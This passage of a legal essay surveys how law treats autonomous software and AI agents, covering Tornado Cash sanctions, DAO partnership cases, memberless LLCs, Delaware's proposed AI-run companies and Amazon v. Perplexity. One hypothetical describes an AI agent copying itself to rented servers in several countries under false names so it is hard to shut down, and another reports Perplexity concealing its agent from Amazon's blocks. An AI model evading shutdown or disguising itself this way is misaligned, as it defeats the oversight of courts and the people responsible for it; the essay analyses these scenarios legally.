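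In "Algorithmic Contracts" (2017), an article Quoine cited at trial, Lauren Scholz suggests that someone who gives a program only vague instructions may not show enough intent to make a promise at all. That question comes before any question of mistake. Boonen had decided in advance to sell at 10 bitcoin, but a manager who tells an AI agent to "keep the office supplied" has decided nothing about 1,000 boxes. The majority's reasoning is also weaker here, because they treated the traders as content with what their programs did "within the ambit of their programmed parameters", and the manager's instruction sets hardly any parameters.

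In most American states, UETA largely answers this objection because it allows programs to form a contract even if nobody knew the terms. Elsewhere the objection is stronger, but accepting it in full would let users escape bad bargains by keeping their instructions vague. A court could instead compare the order with the office's past purchases, and enforce an order for 12 boxes but not one for 1,000.

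## Can autonomous code be owned, sanctioned or sued?

B2C2 owned its trading program and could have switched it off at any time. The makers of some blockchain programs argue that nobody owns their programs or can switch them off. Two American federal courts considered such arguments in November 2024. A judge in San Francisco refused to accept that a business with more than 70 employees was only software. Eight days later, an appeals court in New Orleans held that the US Treasury could not impose sanctions on code that nobody controls.

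### Code without an off switch

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers store and update together. Ethereum, the blockchain in most of these cases, has two kinds of account. A person uses a private key, which works like a password, to control an ordinary account. The other kind is a smart contract, a program with its own address. Anyone can pay a fee to send it money or instructions, and the network's computers then run its code.

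Developers often keep a way to change a smart contract after publishing it. The code lets a particular account update or pause the contract, and whoever has that account's key can use this permission. Developers can make the contract immutable by deleting the permission or assigning it to an address for which nobody has a key. They cannot undo this later, because restoring the permission would require changing the code.

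No single person can then stop the program, although the network as a whole could. In 2016 a thief drained The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and most of the network adopted new software that moved the money back. Such a change requires broad agreement among the people who run the computers and is very rare.

### The Tornado Cash pools

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Suppose Ann deposits 100 ether in one of its pools. She receives a secret key and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Anyone reading the blockchain can connect the two payments if she is the only customer, but if thousands of people use the pool, it is very hard to tell which withdrawal is hers.

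Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, describes how the developers of Tornado Cash gave up control of its pools. They published the software in 2019 and at first could update the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty smart contracts, including the pools, were immutable. The developers then created a DAO, whose members could vote on some optional features but could not change the pools.

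Tyler Almeida donated to the Ukrainian war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. North Korea's Lazarus Group used Tornado Cash to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash, and by November the entry covered 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could no longer legally use the pools, and Almeida, Joseph Van Loon and four other users sued the Treasury.

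### Why the code was not property

The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the President block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury, holding that Tornado Cash was an entity, that the smart contracts were property, and that the DAO had an interest in them because it profited from the service. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed his decision solely on the question of property.

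The statute does not define "property", so Willett looked up its ordinary meaning in dictionaries from the 1970s. Property is something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep others from using it. Nobody can keep anyone from using the Tornado Cash pools, so the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money even with the sanctions in force.

The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which count contracts and services "of any nature" as property. Willett rejected both routes:

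- A contract needs at least two parties. The Texas judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, whose owner makes a standing offer to the public. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can restock it, unplug it or withdraw the offer, whereas nobody could do any of this to the pools.
- A service involves human effort, and the pools involve none. They are tools that people use in providing a service. In any case, Tornado Cash did not own them.

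Kerr also used the vending machine to explain contracts made by simple programs. Willett's reply shows that this explanation depends on the machine having an owner, because without one, a customer who puts in money has nobody to make a contract with. Willett assumed, without considering the question, that "just software code" could not itself be the other party.

His point about services is less convincing. A company that sells automatic translation plainly provides a service, even if no employee sees the text. People built the translator and keep it running, but people built the pools too. If other courts required human effort for each use, much of what AI agents do for customers would not count as a service.

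The sanctions were also probably less futile than Willett implied. A pool hides transactions well only when many people use it, so a ban that drove away law-abiding Americans would have made it less useful to North Korea. But his decision rests on the meaning of "property", and even an effective measure can fall outside the statute. He acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the Treasury's authority and said only Congress could change that.

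### What the ruling gave the code

The U.S. Department of the Treasury chose not to appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). On 21 March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist and presented this as its own choice. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes the Treasury's explanation, which refers to "novel legal and policy issues". In a *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court, the Treasury argued that the lawsuit no longer had any purpose.

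The users objected that the Treasury could impose the sanctions again, and Judge Robert Pitman agreed. His order, quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*, declared the designation unlawful and set it aside. *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* (Keely, 2025) reported on 30 April that he also permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

The appeal ruling is narrow. Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Issues Rare Finding* (2024) notes that it binds only the courts of one circuit, covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and protects only immutable contracts. It also leaves prosecutors largely free to pursue people, as Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* explains. American prosecutors charged two of Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, over money laundering, although the developers had given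 up control of the pools in 2020. A mixer with an operator is an easier target. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that another appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog.

In Hohfeld's terms, the Treasury turned out to lack a power it thought it had. This benefited users, who could go back to the pools without breaking sanctions law. The pools gained no rights. They cannot own the ether that passes through them or go to court, and they would have no legal claim if Congress banned Americans from using them.

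The one apparent exception is immunity from ownership, which Kurki lists among the incidents of legal personhood. The Fifth Circuit has held that nobody can own an immutable smart contract, but that does not make the contract a partial legal person, just as the high seas are not one because nobody can own them. The immunity is valuable to people because an owner could otherwise sell them or put them to work. A smart contract has no comparable interest for the law to protect, and the court did not suggest otherwise.

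### A summons in a chat box

A DAO raises a different question because it consists of people as well as code. Its members usually hold tokens that let them vote on how to run the software or spend the shared funds. If the members never register a company, an injured customer may not know whom to sue. American courts have answered this question with two legal categories much older than blockchains.

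An *unincorporated association* is a group of people who join for a common purpose without setting up a company, as members of a club might. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* gives the federal definition, which requires a voluntary group of persons formed by mutual consent. A court can treat the group as a defendant under its own name. A *general partnership* exists when two or more persons carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner is normally liable for all the business's debts. If a partnership owes $10 million and has $2 million, the creditor can demand the remaining $8 million from any one partner, who must then try to recover the others' shares.

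The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, used the first category against Ooki DAO. The facts appear in a 2023 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*. A company called bZeroX ran a platform where people could bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. bZeroX held "administrator keys", which let it change the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki. According to the CFTC, the founders believed that this would put the platform beyond the reach of regulators.

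The Ooki DAO had no office where anyone could deliver a summons, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website, as Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* describes, and also posted them on the DAO's online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this in December 2022, partly because the CFTC had evidence that the DAO actually knew about the lawsuit.

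Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. Orrick held that Ooki DAO was an association, so the act applied to it. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. He also permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 8715-23* (2023).

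A default judgment is a weak test of a legal theory, because the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. But four outside groups from the cryptocurrency industry did file opposing arguments with Orrick, including that the token holders' votes did not control the trading platform. He rejected that argument because the token holders controlled the administrator keys.

Orrick could not order the software to stop, but he ordered the DAO and the companies hosting its website to take the site down. He thought this might be the only way to give the ban on further violations any effect. A smart contract can keep running after its website is taken down, but most customers would struggle to use it without the site.

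### Partners who never signed anything

A hack of the same platform led to a private lawsuit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of the platform's developers into exposing private keys and stole about $55 million. Nineteen users who had lost about $1.7 million of it sued for negligence and argued that the token holders were all partners (Midpage, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, 2023). In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego allowed that theory to go forward.

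The judge was unimpressed by a founder's remarks about avoiding regulation. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* quotes the court's warning against partnerships that seek the advantages of commerce "without corresponding liabilities". Yet the users' theory is so broad that, in principle, somebody who bought one token out of curiosity could be liable for millions of dollars.

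In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Chhabria (2024) considered a narrower version of this question. Lido pools customers' ether and earns rewards by using it as collateral for checking Ethereum transactions. Customers receive 90% of the rewards, the operators who check the transactions receive 5%, and Lido keeps 5%, or about $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in spring 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued Lido and four investment firms that held its tokens, claiming that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities.

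Lido did not respond. A company called Dolphin, which said that unaffiliated token holders had created it, appeared instead and argued that Lido was only a set of programs that anyone could copy. It said that the token holders' votes were just polls, and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. Judge Vince Chhabria called this last argument circular. He reasoned that Samuels was suing the people who ran a particular business with a treasury and a payroll, whatever software they used. He added that the investment firms did not have "the audacity to argue that Lido is just software".

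The firms argued that Lido did not work like a partnership. Under California law, a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, but anyone can buy a Lido token. Chhabria replied that partners may agree to different rules, even without saying so. Lido's founders had built it to admit token buyers, so he treated the software's design as evidence of what the people behind it had agreed.

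Samuels did not claim that every token holder was a partner, only those able to take a meaningful part in running the business. Three of the four firms plausibly met that test:

- Paradigm had bought 10% of the tokens and reportedly guided Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz had paid $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly had spent $25 million, and then voted for Lido to sell it more tokens. Chhabria found this a closer call.

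Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because buying tokens and praising the project were not enough to make it a partner. This test protects small investors but gives large ones a reason to stay quiet. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, also warns that later buyers could be liable for a DAO's old debts, although Chhabria left open whether a partner could avoid liability for what happened before it joined.

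Both partnership decisions came at an early stage, when judges must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither finally decided who the partners were. A DAO's members can avoid much of the danger by forming a company. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions that Wyoming and Utah have passed special statutes on DAOs.

### Who holds the keys

These decisions are more consistent than their different results suggest. Ooki's token holders could suspend trading, and Lido's could choose who handled customers' ether, but Tornado Cash's members had no control over the pools. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* concludes that the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably not help a DAO that keeps some control over its software, as many do.

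The courts also faced different questions. The Treasury wanted to block the Tornado Cash pools, so Willett had to decide whether anyone could own them. The CFTC and Samuels wanted to hold someone liable for a business, so the judges in their cases looked for a group of people. Willett expressly left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity". A later court could decide that the Tornado Cash DAO is an association that a customer can sue, but that it does not own the pools.

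None of these rules was written for autonomous software. Congress passed the sanctions statute in 1977, and partnership law is much older. Yet they give developers an awkward choice about whether to keep the keys that control a program. A developer who keeps them can repair a bug, but the keys can be evidence of control in court, and a thief may steal them, as happened at bZx. Throwing the keys away removes both problems, but then nobody can pause the program while a thief empties it, and a customer might still sue the developer for releasing faulty code.

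### An AI agent on nobody's account

Suppose an AI agent buys and resells office supplies. It has $50,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own rented computers, and the people who set it up have deleted their passwords. It orders 1,000 boxes of paper on credit, and the supplier never receives the $60,000 it is owed.

If three friends launched the agent and share its profits, the supplier would first cite the DAO cases. The friends went into business together, and they can be partners without having seen the order. They would reply that they no longer manage anything, and taking part in management is relevant under Chhabria's test. The supplier could answer that they designed the business and still collect its earnings. That seems the better argument, though no court in these cases has had to decide the question.

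If one person launched the agent alone, the DAO cases are little help to the supplier, because both an association and a partnership need at least two people. The supplier would have to show that the order was legally that person's own act. This argument is plausible if the person receives the profits, but harder to make if they died a year ago or never took any money out.

If nobody were behind the agent, Willett's reasoning about contracts would apply, because the supplier dealt with software and there was no other party. The supplier could perhaps take back any boxes it could find, but nobody would owe it $60,000. The money in the wallet is property, unlike an immutable smart contract, but a court could not make the agent hand over the key.

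The rest of *Van Loon* applies poorly to an AI agent. The Tornado Cash pools are small programs that the whole Ethereum network runs. A large AI model needs powerful computers and would be far too expensive to run inside a smart contract. The owner of those computers can unplug them, as the owner of a vending machine can. Even if a court never found out who had launched the agent, it could order the hosting company to shut the computers down, much as Orrick ordered Ooki's web hosts to act.

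Sanctions would be less straightforward. If North Korean hackers used the agent to move money, the Treasury could block the hackers' own funds. To block the agent's $50,000 under the 1977 statute, the Treasury would have to show that a foreign country or national had an interest in the money, and an AI agent is neither. The Treasury might argue that the hackers gained an interest by using the agent, but Willett did not decide what counts as an interest.

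The agent would be harder to shut down if it had copied itself to rented computers in several countries and paid each host under a false name. Somebody could still switch off the machine running each copy, but a court would first have to find them all.

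## Can an AI system hold property or run a company?

An AI agent can control property but cannot own it, because only a legal person can own property. It can also run someone else's business. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April, where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the employees. Ordinary company law may also allow a founder to leave a company under a program's control with no owner, although no court has decided whether that works. Delaware officials have drafted a statute that would deliberately put AI agents in charge of companies, but each company would have an owner.

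### The key to the wallet

The AI agent that trades in office supplies controls the $50,000 in its cryptocurrency wallet because it has the private key. The blockchain network doesn't check whether a human sent a transfer.

Suppose a founder paid the $50,000 into the wallet and later died. She cannot have given the money to the agent, because a gift needs a recipient who can own it. The money therefore probably belongs to her heirs, along with any profits the agent has made. They cannot spend it without a copy of the key, but if they find one, they can empty the wallet and the agent has no legal claim against them.

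The agent can still spend the money in a way that binds the heirs. Since 2022, many states have added rules on digital assets to the Uniform Commercial Code. Under these rules, someone who gives value for such an asset in good faith, takes control of it and doesn't know of anyone else's claim to it gets it free of such claims. If the agent buys $10,000 worth of paper, the heirs can't recover the money from a supplier who meets these conditions. Only a "person" can have control under the rules, so the agent has no legal control of the wallet, but it can in practice end the heirs' ownership of what the wallet holds.

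### A company without members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person, so it can own the wallet. Its owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. They set most of its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement.

Shawn Bayern used this freedom in a 2014 article, "Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC". If Maria followed his method during her lifetime, she would take four steps:

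1. She files the papers to create an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the AI agent decides.
3. She transfers the AI agent and the $50,000 to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

Bayern relied on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model statute that a number of states have adopted. Under section 701(a)(3), a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Section 110 lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The 90-day rule is not among them, so Maria can override it in her agreement. Under section 111, the agreement binds the company even if the company never agreed to it, so the company arguably still has to follow the program after she leaves.

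The wording of the second step matters because only a "person" can be a manager under the model act, and the definition of a person does not cover software. In Bayern's method, the operating agreement makes the company's actions depend on the program's output, just as a weather-dependent contract depends on a thermometer reading, without appointing the program to any position.

If this works, the company owns the wallet and can rent a warehouse or sue a customer. Under UETA, the program's orders would bind the company as the acts of its electronic agent. The program would still own nothing and would itself be the company's property, but nobody would be left with the right to overrule it.

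### Would a court accept it?

In "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2018), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, rejected Bayern's argument. He argued that LLC statutes allow a gap in membership so that a business can survive while somebody replaces the last member. A judge who considered that purpose would be unlikely to conclude that the legislature had granted software an independent existence without mentioning software.

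The statutory text also causes difficulties for a company with no members. The model act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and without members nobody could amend it or complain of a breach. Section 111 partly addresses this, because the company remains bound by the agreement. State statutes also differ. Delaware's LLC statute dissolves a company with no members unless, within 90 days or another period set in the agreement, a new member joins or the last member's representative agrees to continue the company. A founder could set the period at a thousand years, but a judge might not accept that as a period for finding a replacement.

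Scherer's reading seems more likely to prevail, at least if the founder openly removes the 90-day rule. Bayern also described a way around the rule. Maria could create two companies, make each the sole member of the other, and withdraw from both. Each company would always have a member, so a judge who wanted to close them would need a different legal ground.

Someone would also have to bring the case, and under the model act, only a member can ask a court to dissolve a company because its business is unlawful. A state can dissolve a company that fails to pay its fees or file its annual report, but an AI agent could pay and file on time.

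Removing all the humans from a corporation is harder, because Delaware requires every director to be a natural person and the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be.

### Fifty states competing for fees

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, extended the argument in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018). He thought a program could gain control of almost any type of company, whether or not Bayern was right about members, because the states that register companies don't check who controls them. A founder could leave a human name on the forms and let a program make every decision.

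LoPucki attributed the lack of a human-control requirement to competition between states. A founder can register a company in any state and do business in the others, and states collect fees for each registration. A state that demanded proof of human control would lose registrations to states that didn't. He expected criminals to be among the first to use companies controlled by programs, since prosecutors cannot imprison a program and a program can easily abandon one company for another.

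Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make companies less anonymous. The Act required most companies to report their owners and controllers to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

No memberless company controlled by a program is publicly known to exist. This is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because many states do not publish the names of an LLC's members. But founders also have little reason to try, since a founder who withdraws gives up the profits and still risks a lawsuit over the company she set up.

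### Management by smart contract

LLC law was made for other purposes, but Wyoming's legislature deliberately addressed software in its 2021 statute on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). The statute's main purpose was to give DAO members the liability protection that token holders in unregistered DAOs lack. As passed, it let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" company, in which a smart contract takes the place of managers.

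Wyoming's DAO statute has two safeguards that Bayern's company lacks. Somebody must be able to update the smart contract, which rules out immutable code like the Tornado Cash pools. A DAO also dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. In 2024 the state added a separate legal form for nonprofit DAOs, which must have at least 100 members.

The legislators had voting by token holders in mind, and a large AI model cannot run inside a smart contract. A founder could probably get around this limit by writing a short smart contract that carries out instructions from an account the AI agent controls. The smart contract would formally be the manager, but the AI agent would make the decisions.

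### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware proposal would name the AI agent itself as manager. In 2025 the state's legislators passed a resolution on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial that exempts companies from some of the usual rules. According to Delaware News, Senator Stephanie Hansen said it would put the state "ahead of other states". A subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then worked on the framework, with ideas from a group that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez had formed.

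The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. A single member would own the AIC and appoint an AI agent to manage it "without routine human supervision". The draft's general rules would let a human be the member, but during the trial period only a Delaware company or similar organisation could apply.

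Humans must fill three roles. The applicant must name a human contact for the committee that supervises the trial, and the member needs a human representative. The AIC's registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers for the AIC, must have an officer or manager who is generally at the firm's Delaware office during business hours. None of these people has to approve what the AI agent does.

The member keeps the power to replace the AI agent or close the company, and only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) goes further than the draft and describes a company that could sue at the agent's direction. If the AI agent stops working, the member must run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days.

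Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the word "person" includes an AI agent when it refers to the manager, and the manager is "an agent of the AIC". This would depart from the Restatement, which treats programs as tools, but only for one type of company. The AI agent still would not own anything, because the AIC owns the wallet, the stock and the claims against customers. The draft says the member owes the company duties of loyalty and care. It does not give the manager those duties, although general agency law might.

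The draft also addresses the problem of knowledge that troubled the Singapore courts. An AIC and its AI agent would be presumed to know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its training, and the agent would be presumed to intend the foreseeable consequences of its acts. If an AIC charged a malfunctioning buyer $600 for a $60 box of paper, it could not easily defend itself by saying that no human had noticed. These presumptions would give practical force to DeMott's worry about a company having to answer for everything its program could have inferred.

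### Who pays when an AIC fails?

An AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone. An injured customer could not make the member pay merely because the AIC was the member's tool or agent, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred. The member would still be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

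The capital test in the Delaware General Assembly draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum amount. If the minimum were $100,000 and an AIC owed a paper supplier $60,000, the AIC would need total assets of more than $160,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or something close to it. It would also have to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its type of business.

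Suppose the AI agent wipes a customer's records, causing $5 million of damage, and the AIC has only $200,000. Under the liability shield, the customer can apparently recover only that $200,000. But the member must also add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this duty makes the member cover the whole $5 million and leaves the member with very little protection. The drafters can hardly have intended that, since another clause protects the member from liability "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile the two provisions unless the legislature does so first.

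The trial would limit who is exposed to this risk. An AIC could test its product only with other organisations, so Fowler could not buy eggs from one. Before doing business, it would have to disclose the liability shield and state that Delaware does not endorse it. These rules would not protect outsiders, such as a pedestrian injured by an AIC's delivery robot.

### No life without a member

An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, without a 90-day grace period, and the operating agreement cannot change this. This blocks the method Bayern found in the model act. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC, which prevents the simplest form of mutual ownership. The draft does not expressly stop an AIC from buying the ordinary LLC that is its member, which would also leave two companies owning each other, but the supervising committee could shut it down.

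A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for unlawful activity, lack of capital or business outside its purpose. The court could also dissolve an AIC that had lacked an AI agent for 30 days. During a test, which could last up to 24 months, the Secretary of State could act immediately without going to court. Each applicant would have to swear that it could terminate its AI agent. The whole statute would expire 36 months after enactment.

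### What the public would see

Government Technology reports that Patrick Callahan of the Delaware commission said a sandbox would involve "regulators, and the public" from the start. But the Delaware General Assembly's draft text gives the public only a small role, since it exempts applicants' records, including their testing plans and their reports to the supervising committee, from the state's freedom of information law. Committee members must keep these records confidential, though the committee can share them with other regulators and grand juries.

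The public register would show the name of the AIC, its member, its registered agent and its purpose. The operating agreement must summarise the AI agent's structure, abilities and training, but nobody has to file it, and the public certificate "may not include other information". A pedestrian hurt by an AIC's robot could therefore find out which company owned the AIC but not which AI model was running it. The committee would publish a final report within six months of the end of the last test and could publish interim results earlier.

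Companies often won't join a trial if competitors can read their plans, so some secrecy is reasonable. Secrecy about accidents is harder to justify, because if an AI agent caused harm in one test, other businesses using the same model would have good reason to know.

### The case for the plan, and Comer's questions

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented the plan to the public in July. John Nay, who also co-wrote *The Phantom Agent*, runs Norm Ai. Stan points out that one of the two would run the programme and the other founded the firm building it. She also traces the idea to a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI system from running a company. On that view, the AIC would supervise something founders can already attempt.

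They argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity makes an AI agent's conduct traceable and creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They are right about tracing, since an AIC would have a registered owner and an address for legal papers. Their point about damages is weaker, because a company that uses an AI agent today is already a target, with all its assets at stake. If the company moved the agent into an AIC, an injured customer might be able to recover damages only from the AIC's capital. Supporters need to show that the trial would bring in agents that nobody can currently trace, but people who want to stay hidden are unlikely to apply.

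Delaware also has a financial interest, as LoPucki would have predicted. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) cites local reporting that Patibanda-Sanchez highlighted the fees AICs could generate. Company taxes and fees already bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC, so 10,000 of them would add $10 million a year.

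On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to ask for documents on safety assessments and on industry's part in the plan. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The headline of his news release, which Targeted News Service carried, includes the phrases "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". According to TechSpot, the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker also found the liability shield too generous and poorly justified. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

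A committee proposed the legislation in June, Spotlight Delaware reported, but according to Quinn, nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly by 19 November. The bill will probably follow in 2027. It needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

### A thousand companies with the same defect

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, objects to legal personhood for AI on economic grounds. He treats it as a grant of limited liability and asks who bears the cost when an AI entity causes harm, according to the abstract of his paper on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

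Zucca begins with the fact that such entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a business has 100 AI agents and $5 million. If one agent causes $2 million of harm, the victim can recover all of it. If the business puts each agent in a separate company with $50,000, the victim can recover only $50,000. Requiring minimum capital for each company therefore does little to help victims recover more. Zucca finds that the business would keep most of its liability protection even if it put a few agents in each company.

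Insurance is the usual remedy for small, underfunded businesses, and it works because they rarely all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing $100,000 of harm that they cannot pay for. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies fail each year, and a common fund of $3 million is almost always enough. If all 1,000 run on the same model and a single defect makes them fail together, the long-run average is still 10 failures a year, but they all happen in about one year out of 100. The harm that year is $100 million, and the fund can cover only 3% of it.

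The model's developer is the company best able to prevent harm by an AI entity, but Zucca argues that it bears only a small fraction of that harm under current law. He compares the developer to a bank that bundles loans and sells them to investors. Regulators generally make the bank keep at least 5% of the risk so that it has some reason to check the loans. Victims of an AI entity are worse off than those investors because they never chose the risk and could not charge for taking it. Zucca calculates that the developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If outsiders cannot observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm that its defects cause.

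Stricter capital rules would not necessarily help. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. A similar rule for developers would not cover a shared defect with a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, because that is below the 0.5% risk that the rule allows. If a developer spent money cutting the chance to 0.1%, its capital requirement would stay the same, so the rule would not reward the improvement.

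Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still work under different rules. Courts would add together the liabilities of entities under common control, and developers would be liable for defects in their models and hold capital to cover that liability. The Delaware draft includes neither rule. It measures capital company by company, sets no limit on how many AICs one member can own, and gives the developer no special liability. The member's duty to add money might help victims if courts enforce it literally, but a member with little money could not pay much. During a small trial, the committee can prevent the worst of these problems by refusing applicants, but it would lose that control if Delaware later opened the AIC to anyone who filed a form and paid the fee.

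## How do courts apply statutes about persons to AI systems?

Many statutes apply only to persons. A federal law against hacking punishes "whoever" gets into a computer without permission, patent law requires an inventor, and copyright law protects authors. When an AI system does what such a statute describes, a court can look for a person or company behind the system, or decide that the statute applies to nobody. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a 2026 case about a shopping agent, an appeals court treated the agent's user as that person. The courts that heard Stephen Thaler's claims for an AI inventor and an AI artist found no such person, because Thaler insisted that no human had done the inventing or the painting.

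### The shopping agent Amazon wanted to keep out

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. It includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how it works. If a user asks for toilet paper from Amazon:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
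2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping without ever contacting Amazon's servers.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. The dispute centred on the "user-agent string", a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Perplexity could have used this string to reveal when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it, but chose not to. Amazon tried other technical blocks and sent a warning letter, then sued in November 2025.

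Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes hacking a crime and lets victims sue. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. Amazon's customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but she thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission too. The ban never took effect, because the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

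### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction altogether. Judge Milan Smith wrote for a three-judge panel that Amazon would probably fail to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

He first considered Perplexity's own servers. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that accessing a computer means entering it. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but they never entered Amazon's computers.

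Amazon could still argue that Perplexity had accessed Amazon through the Assistant. Smith replied that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes Smith's conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was the person accessing Amazon, with the tool's help.

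Smith supported this with a dictionary and a federal definition of "whoever" that includes individuals, companies, associations and partnerships. That definition comes from the chapter on firearms, but the general definition for federal statutes is almost the same. Either definition would cover one of Delaware's proposed AI-run companies, but not the AI agent running it.

The text does not explain why the tool was the user's rather than Perplexity's. Both the user and Perplexity gave it instructions, and Perplexity's were much more detailed. Smith's answer depends on where the Assistant ran and who asked for the toilet paper.

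That was also how he dealt with two earlier cases about Facebook. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. It sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The judges compared Power to a man who carries a shotgun into a bank to fetch a friend's jewellery from her safe deposit box, and said the bank could throw him out even though he had her permission.

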